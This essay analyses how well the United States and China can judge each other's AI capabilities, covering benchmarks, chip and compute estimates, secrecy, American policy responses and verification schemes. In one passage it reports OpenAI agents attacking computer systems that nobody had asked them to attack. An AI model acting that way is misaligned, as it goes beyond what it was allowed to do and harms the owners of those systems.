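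The public threat assessment that American intelligence agencies released in March 2025 described a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, but didn't estimate the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities.

The latest Chinese models have made the gap between the two countries harder to judge. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which analysts thought could narrow the gap within "weeks", according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One index is not enough to show that China has caught up, because Kimi K3 had done well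 on some tests and badly on others.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test can make the gap large or make it vanish. These are CAISI's results for the same two models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly not | 46% | 79% |
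| PortBench | Software | No | 44% | 78% |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models. The gap is 7 points on the public software test and 34 on the private one. It may be wider on the private test because public questions, or close copies, got into DeepSeek's training data. Developers may also train their models on the kinds of task that well-known benchmarks contain, which would raise scores faster than general ability.

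Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

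CAISI's results could be doubted because it belongs to a government competing with China and outsiders can't check its private tests. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. *How far behind are open models?* also found a wider gap on private tests than on public ones, so the difference isn't unique to CAISI.

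Another possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. A distilled model might imitate the stronger model well on familiar tasks but do worse on new ones. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's results on hacking tests support the accusation, but a model trained with less compute might show the same weakness without distillation.

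Those tests come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

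Future tests of this kind may be harder to interpret. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If that model scores badly, an American tester won't know whether Moonshot lacks the ability or has removed it from the public version. This matters for deterrence by doubt, because cyberattacks are one of the main ways a hidden AI could hurt an attacker.

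The midpoints of the eight estimates in the first table have a standard deviation of about 1.7 months, so the United States seems to see Chinese models fairly well. Some of that spread isn't due to secrecy, since CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed by six months about a model that anyone can download. But none of the estimates includes unreleased Chinese models, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. American planners should therefore be less certain than the spread suggests, which could push their planning estimates higher.

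### Compute, chips and use

The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at 9 to 1, and Wang puts it at about 7 to 1. Parrack considers this lead more important than a few months of research, because more compute allows more experiments and more AI workers. As AI takes over more of the research, the side with more compute can make progress faster.

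Satellite photographs give the best view of individual sites. Cottier and Bye found that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They searched widely for large AI data centers in China and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. By their figures, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Huawei's total sales of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, through March 2026 would equal only about 690,000 H100s.

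The photographs also show how fast China is building. Coloured smears on the cooling fans show that they are turning, which means the building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. It projects 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Because a new building takes about two years to become fully operational, the leading state can use this information to foresee a rise in compute more than a year ahead.

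Chip production is harder to see. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply estimates of each company's output by the performance of its chips, and project that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. The gap in compute between the two countries is smaller, partly because China also has Nvidia chips, both legally bought and smuggled, and can rent computers abroad.

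Official estimates can be far off. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The sales estimates that Cottier and Bye use imply that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026. That total covers a longer period and probably includes many chips made with parts that Huawei had stockpiled from Taiwan. Even so, anyone who relied on the official's figure would have underestimated how many chips Chinese companies could buy.

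Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. American analysts can't see how much of it Huawei smuggles, but they can be fairly confident that smuggling won't close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Spending figures also suggest a US lead. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

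China does better on use, although the public figures are older. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had averaged about 13% of its traffic over a year and reached almost 30% in some weeks. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in the country in June 2025. Neither figure measures how good the models are, and heavy use takes up scarce chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that by September 2026 Huawei had shelved its plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand far exceeded supply.

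### What China shows and what it hides

Much of China's openness is commercial. Open weights attract customers who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese service, and developers publish papers and code partly to win users and recruits. Huawei presented its chip roadmap in 2025 and a faster version in September 2026, presumably because customers want to know what they can buy later. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it must now publish accounts. Local officials also like to announce progress, and one such notice helped Epoch AI predict when the next building at Horinger would open.

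Releasing a model's weights is a commercial choice that a company can reverse. Alibaba, which built its reputation on open-weight models, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest 2025 model. If more companies did the same, outsiders could no longer test the best Chinese models unobserved.

Chinese developers seldom reveal how much compute they have or how they use it. Outsiders learned a good deal about DeepSeek's compute from a leaked transcript of remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the transcript and considers whether the delivery company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as it says it did. Analysts can check whether such a claim is technically plausible, but that doesn't establish that it is true.

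American companies are secretive about training compute as well, so this silence needn't be Chinese policy. Chip yields, the share of manufactured chips that work, are a trade secret everywhere. American export controls give Chinese companies another reason for secrecy, since admitting that they had smuggled Nvidia chips or found a way around the controls would invite new restrictions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless it requires sellers to identify their customers, and expresses hope that the government secretly has a credible estimate.

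Other secrecy comes more clearly from the state. Chinese supercomputing centers used to submit their machines to the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers. They stopped submitting their best ones after the United States imposed sanctions on several centers, and outside experts believe that at least two Chinese machines among the world's fastest never appeared on the list. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Military and intelligence projects are secret in both countries.

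The Chinese government may not know about every model that Chinese companies build. It makes companies register generative AI services offered to the public, but the 2023 rules exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. A strong unreleased model could therefore be a company's secret, a state secret or both, and a foreign analyst would have trouble telling which.

### What China can see of American AI

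China can see much of what the United States puts into AI. American companies announce their data centers, and many publish accounts that show what they spend. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion. Satellites can photograph data center sites in the United States as easily as those in China.

American models are harder for China to examine than Chinese models are for the United States. CAISI can download Chinese weights and run them on its own computers, and American developers switch off some safeguards so that it can measure what their models can do. Chinese testers can neither download the best American models nor test them with those safeguards off. OpenAI stopped serving developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control. The distillation accusations imply that Chinese developers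 still use American models through intermediaries, but the versions they reach refuse many dangerous requests. Beijing may therefore know least about American AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Unreleased models widen the uncertainty. To see how, call the time between finishing a model and releasing it the developer's delay. Then

real gap = gap between released models + American delay − Chinese delay.

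Suppose, with invented numbers, that released Chinese models are 7 months behind released American ones, and that Chinese developers release their models 1 month after finishing them. If Beijing thinks the American delay is between 1 and 6 months, it should put the real gap between 7 and 12 months. Washington can ask American companies about their delay but has to guess the Chinese one. If the American delay is 4 months and Washington thinks the Chinese delay is between 0 and 3, it should put the gap between 8 and 11 months. The two governments can disagree about the gap even when they look at the same released models, because each is unsure about the other country's delay.

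Anthropic's published charts of its internal models gave outsiders, including Chinese journalists, a rare look at this hidden lead. Other disclosures are less complete. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers speed up. A Chinese analyst can read the conclusion but can't check it or learn what caused the acceleration.

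If METR is right, measuring China's lag in months is also misleading. China could stay seven months behind while American progress doubled in speed, and it would then be twice as far behind in capability.

### How the Chinese describe the gap

Chinese leaders and executives often say openly that they are behind. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke of weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies and told officials to face up to the gap. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that June that his company's chips were still a generation behind American ones and the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. DeepSeek wrote in a December 2025 technical paper that its latest model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

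eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations in January 2026. At a conference in Beijing that month, Justin Lin, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap might actually be widening, despite the excitement about Chinese open-weight models.

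These statements are useful evidence because the speakers know things that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to sound modest. An executive who stresses the shortage of chips may be asking Beijing for support, and Ren had reason to persuade Washington that Huawei wasn't worth further sanctions. When the same companies sell models, they emphasize what the models do well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises "major advances" in coding and financial research. A Chinese company may therefore overstate what its products can do and understate what its chips can do, and an American analyst has to correct for both.

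The Chinese government also judges its position by more than the quality of its best model. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and similar applications to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials who care most about these targets, or about making chips without foreign help, can measure their progress without knowing what American laboratories have yet to release. Officials who expect AI to start improving itself soon do need to know about those unreleased models, because they consider them the most important measure of China's position.

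## How American decisions have responded to estimates of Chinese AI

Since January 2025, American leaders' sharpest public reactions to Chinese AI have followed the release of models that anyone could download. If Chinese secrecy were driving the United States, its leaders would react most strongly when they suspected China of hiding something, and relax after a clear look. Earlier ignorance may still have contributed to these reactions, because a release only shocks people who expected less. Officials may also act on classified intelligence, in which case the public record understates the importance of hidden capability.

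### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a lower cost. A week later Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its value (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. According to Meyer (2025), DeepSeek appeared to have blindsided his administration as well as investors.

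Investors mainly feared that AI developers would need fewer expensive chips, which was a reason to spend less, not to race harder. In Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), Trump similarly calls a cheaper method "a positive" and hopes American companies will find it too, instead of "spending billions and billions".

DeepSeek had hidden little about its models. It had published a technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, a month earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that his company had for over a year seen DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer. The surprise in Washington and on Wall Street therefore came more from inattention than from Chinese secrecy. Secrecy may have added to the surprise, because the widely quoted training cost of under $6 million for V3 left out earlier research and experiments, and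 outsiders couldn't see the total.

It is hard to show that DeepSeek made the United States move faster. Microsoft had already announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that financial year, and Trump had presented a privately funded $500 billion infrastructure plan days before the shares fell.

The argument for tighter chip controls also predated the sell-off. Amodei had made it on 6 January with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025). Afterwards, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". By contrast, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use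 their compute more efficiently.

DeepSeek lost some users quickly. On 31 January the governor of Texas banned its app from state government devices because he was worried about where users' data went, not how good the model was.

### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It recommended fewer regulations, faster permits for data centers and power plants, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. The administration feared that a rival would take the lead in AI and set the world's standards.

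Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, and his order already made American dominance in AI the goal. The sell-off therefore could not have prompted the plan, though DeepSeek may have influenced its contents. The plan's measures included encouraging American open-weight models and having CAISI evaluate Chinese ones, and both look like responses to capabilities that Chinese developers had displayed.

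The plan also recommended collecting more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. This was a response to hidden capability, but it did not call for faster development. The plan's main proposals on energy and regulation fit the administration's wider politics and might have appeared without any Chinese competitor, so the plan as a whole is mostly not a response to Chinese capability, whether displayed or hidden.

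### Chip exports, 2025–2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. According to Nvidia, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Of the decisions considered here, this one comes closest to a reaction to something hidden, although officials couldn't see how China would use the chips, rather than how good its AI was.

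In July the administration said it would allow H20 sales again. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. Estimates of Chinese AI can't easily explain this reversal, because they hadn't fallen. Moonshot AI had released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, just before the July decision. Nvidia's lobbying and the trade talks over Chinese rare earths are more likely explanations.

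A high estimate of Chinese capability can also be an argument for selling chips to China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that Huawei was catching up and that overly strict controls would give it customers. On this view, the better Huawei's chips are, the less it harms China to withhold Nvidia's. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic took the other side in Senate testimony on 2 December, calling access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Six days later, Trump announced the H200 decision.

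*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing. The loosening could also mean that officials thought the American lead was safe enough to give up part of it in exchange for sales. Either way, uncertainty about China didn't push the controls steadily in one direction.

### The House report, November 2026

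On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

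The chairs were reacting largely to capabilities that a Chinese model had already shown. In September an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The chairs concluded that Washington could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

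Some American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen, helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system.

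The chairs were partly concerned about things they couldn't see. They thought Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. The report also has a classified annex. The chairs found it hard to tell how widely Americans use the models, because companies can download them for free and run them on their own servers. But that information is in American companies' own records, so Beijing isn't hiding it.

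Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs recommended both keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building American open-weight alternatives. These recommendations do not have the force of law. The first would disadvantage China, while the second would increase American effort, but more on cheap, adaptable models than on the most advanced ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* describes a similar appeal to the president from two senior House Republicans.

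In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts call the investigation politically driven and predict that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. Higher costs are plausible, since companies chose Chinese models in large part for their low price. But politics alone doesn't explain the concern about cyberattacks, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology also identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

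### Slowing down in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason was about China. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

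People raised China in the debate mainly as an objection to slowing AI development. Trump said that the United States was leading and that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that China would overtake the United States under a moratorium, according to *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). Leavy (2026) made the same objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

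Trump and Johnson's argument depends on what China would do during an American pause, so it is about China's intentions and future speed more than its current capability. Neither said that China might have a secret model, and their argument would apply even if Washington could see every Chinese model.

How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. Suppose China keeps its present pace and doesn't depend on copying American models. If the United States worked at half speed, a lead of *L* months would disappear after 2*L* months, so a lead of four to nine months would last 8 to 18 months. A cautious planner would use the worst-case estimate and allow only 8 months, so uncertainty about the lead shortens the slowdown that the planner thinks is safe.

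Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay would erase the United States' whole lead unless China slowed down as well. This may help explain why he combined the proposal with a request to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

China's commerce ministry saw Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The objection is fair, although Amodei might reply that China has less reason to agree to limits if it expects to catch up.

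Objections to a long pause also don't apply to every safety rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. The estimate is rough, but even an effect several times larger would use up little of that advantage. Johnson's argument against a moratorium doesn't address such rules.

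In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that by November Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He still thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and still wanted both chip controls and coordination with China. Anthropic therefore slowed down without first resolving its uncertainty about China. The delay probably had little effect on the American lead, since smaller-scale research continued and the delay applied only to Anthropic.

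Chinese secrecy would matter more if the two governments tried to agree on a joint slowdown. Each would want proof that the other had slowed down, and hidden training runs could make that proof impossible. In September they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires much less openness than a slowdown agreement would. The American debate has mostly been about whether to slow down at all, so secrecy has not yet been an obstacle to an agreement.

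### Other reasons for American speed

Competition among American companies explains their spending on compute better than fear of China does. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says the laboratories are racing one another to build AGI, and that this drives their spending. He cites estimates that the spending will reach a trillion dollars or more next year.

The rankings after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 fit this account. The model ranked third in the world on one index, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Developers usually need more than two months to plan, train and test a leading model, so the American companies had probably started work on most of these models before they saw Kimi K3.

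Investors add to the pressure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a race for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public while its chief executive called for a slowdown. But investors don't always want companies to go faster. In January 2025 the cheap Chinese model made them doubt that so much spending on chips was necessary.

Politicians also find the comparison with China useful. Edelman thinks American officials often decide what they want first and then cite the race as "a rationalization of policy". In the same discussion Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, says the administration uses the race to explain its drive for more energy and fewer rules. The administration's conclusion hardly changes with the estimate of China's progress, which suggests they are right. When DeepSeek made China look close, the administration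 concluded that American companies had to compete harder. By June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that China trailed "substantially", and the administration still wanted to build quickly and regulate lightly.

This doesn't prove that officials are insincere. A government might think even a large lead is worth extending, or might exaggerate its lead in public while worrying in private. But the officials' public statements don't sound like those of a leading state planning around a worst-case estimate.

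Technology companies also have a stake in how American and Chinese AI are compared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that the technology industry does much of the lobbying for the idea of a race, and likens this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. The US Air Force exaggerated the Soviet threat during the missile gap debate, but its figures were harder to check than claims about China's open-weight models, which anyone can test.

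### Is the race real?

Critics of the race framing argue that it misdescribes what the United States and China are doing. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. He reasons that because Chinese laboratories are behind, but not by years, they could probably follow soon after, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States to the atomic bomb. He also thinks that spreading AI through the economy, which has no finish line, matters as much as having the best model.

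Critics also worry that the framing could be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warns that China might feel compelled to try if Americans act as though it already is. However, China's military and intelligence projects are secret, so the lack of public evidence doesn't rule out such an effort.

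Those who think the threat is real reply that a country can fall dangerously behind even if nobody wins for good. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries will shape the rules for AI, and that democracies should not waste their advantage in compute. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

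The case for a real threat is strongest in cybersecurity. If an American model can find flaws in important software a few months before a Chinese one can, defenders have those months to fix them. Even Chan, who rejects the idea of a single race, thinks it would be bad for the United States if China got a model as capable as Mythos first and could test it on American defenses. A short lead can therefore be valuable for a particular purpose even if it doesn't lead to world domination. This argument rests on what Chinese models have been able to do in tests, and any hidden capability would strengthen it.

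### Speed and costs

Opacity could hurt China by leading the United States to move faster or to take stronger measures against China, and one can happen without the other.

| Episode | What Americans reacted to | Change in American speed | Costs to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Displayed capability | No clear change from earlier plans | Bans on some government devices |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly neither | Support for faster building | Stricter enforcement of chip controls |
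| Chip exports, 2025–2026 | Possible hidden use of chips in April 2025, mostly neither after that | No clear change | Lost access to the H20, then partial relief |
| House report, November 2026 | Mostly displayed capability | Proposed American open-weight models | Proposed limits on Chinese models |
| Slowdown debate, September–December 2026 | Mostly neither | No general slowdown, but a short delay at Anthropic | Amodei's proposal for tighter chip controls |

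Of these American decisions, the chip controls have probably hurt China the most. Chan thinks they are slowing Chinese laboratories now by limiting their compute, but have also pushed China to build its own chip industry, which could make it less dependent on the United States later. Edelman wonders whether the controls strengthened the people in Beijing who already wanted that industry, and says we may never know. None of these episodes can explain why the controls exist, because the United States introduced the main ones in October 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek's release shook the markets.

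Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so banning the two companies from using Chinese models would cost the developers little revenue at first. The losses could grow, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. China would also lose some of the influence it gets when foreign companies build products on its models.

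Chinese secrecy is more clearly connected to American export controls than to the speed of American AI development. If Washington can't see which Chinese buyers will pass chips on to the military, it has a reason to restrict sales to all of them. Smuggling and the use of fake accounts to copy American models, which both depend on concealment, give it further reasons for controls. But the United States might want to limit China's compute even if it knew where every chip went, so it isn't possible to say how much lighter the controls would be if China were more open.

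## Disclosing some things and hiding others

A trailing state can reveal some facts about its programme and hide the rest. If it shows a nervous leader how wide the gap is, the leader may race less hard, loosen its export controls or drop plans for sabotage. The trailing state's choice of facts determines whether it can get these benefits without also showing the leader what to copy or target.

### What each disclosure would give away

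By proving that its capability is low, the trailing state could calm a leader that plans around a worst-case estimate. But it would also show an opportunist that an attack is safe, and lose any concessions it had won through uncertainty about its strength. The leader can test any AI models the trailing state shows it, but can't be sure it has seen the best one.

A trailing state's low level of capability reassures the leader for long only if that state is also progressing slowly. If the leader sees that a rival is far behind but gaining fast, it can estimate when its lead will end, which may make preventive action more tempting. A fast-improving state therefore has another reason to show its level and hide its pace. A slow-improving state could show both by publishing dated test results, though the leader may suspect it of holding back its latest work.

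By disclosing an inventory of its compute, the trailing state would limit what the leader has to fear, since nobody can train a very large model without many chips. It would also reveal any smuggled chips, and shortages the leader could make worse, such as Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The leader can check large data centers by satellite, so it is more likely to believe this disclosure than most.

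If the trailing state published its methods, the leader could better judge whether its rival was about to make a sudden jump. But the leader could copy the methods and, with more compute, might benefit more from them. It also would not know whether its rival had kept better methods secret.

Naming every site would help show that there is no secret project, but it would also give an attacker a list of targets. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, lists concealment as one way to protect AI projects from attack. He thinks most protective measures don't alarm a rival much, because they add little offensive power. The trailing state may therefore lose less goodwill by hiding sites than by hiding capability.

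Proof of limited aims would be the most reassuring, but it is also the hardest to give. Mueller expects foreign audiences to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and to trust actions over words when the two conflict.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. The watching state can respond with war, sabotage, sanctions or weapons of its own. Agreeing on limits would save both states money and reduce their risk, but monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (transparency) without revealing so much that the watching state would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned (security).

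A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose the trailing state promises not to train AI above a certain level, and monitoring catches a violation with probability *t*. The state gains 30 if it cheats and escapes notice, and loses 20 if the monitors catch it. Cheating stops paying when

30(1 − *t*) ≤ 20*t*, so *t* must be at least 0.6.

Keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the leader. Sabotaging the trailing state's AI would be worth −20 if the leader had learned nothing from the monitoring, but inspectors who visit every site raise that value by 60*t*. The leader keeps the agreement only if −20 + 60*t* ≤ 10, which means *t* ≤ 0.5, and no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

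Suppose the monitors use methods that reveal less about the sites, so that the value of sabotage rises by only 35*t*. The leader then keeps its word up to *t* = 0.86, and the agreement holds at any level between 0.6 and 0.86. But if AI progress is so fast that successful cheating is worth 180, *t* must be at least 0.9, and the agreement fails again.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The states could improve monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile, without putting the inspected state at risk.

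The model may understate the risk because in it, a state that shuts out monitors also takes away the military advantage they gave its rival. In practice, a map of data centers would stay useful for years after the inspectors left.

A state that admits weakness to its rival may also be admitting it to its allies. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Among other things, it worried that France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might stop believing that promise.

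Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s in a similar way. The office that Saddam Hussein had told to hide his weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. The CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly read Iraq's refusals as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the two sides would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections hadn't threatened the regime. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group later searched the country thoroughly, but it did so under a military occupation, which doesn't show that any government in power could have accepted such a search.

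Better-designed monitoring can verify compliance while revealing less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty instead relied on narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets.

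### Showing an AI's capability but not its methods or sites

Suppose China let independent evaluators test its best internal models and publish only an overall score for each. The evaluators would not see the training methods or the data centers, so an attacker would learn little. But the scores, like an open-weight release, would prove only a minimum level of capability, and a leading state that fears its rival is strong wants proof of a maximum.

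China could try to prove an upper limit on its capability by accounting for its compute. Say it has 100 units, and evaluators confirm that 70 went into the models they tested and into serving customers. That leaves 30 for a possible secret model. If matching the best American model takes 40 units, China can't be hiding one that good. But if Chinese researchers have found a method that cuts the requirement by a third, to about 27, it could be. So the leader can't infer a limit on capability from a limit on compute without knowing something about China's methods, which China wanted to hide.

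Satellites already show where China's largest data centers are, so measuring the compute used inside them would reveal little to an attacker about their location. Showing that China has no others is harder, because inspectors would have to search places the leader doesn't know about. An AI version of the INF sensor might report how much compute each training run used without revealing its contents, but it would work only on chips the monitors knew about.

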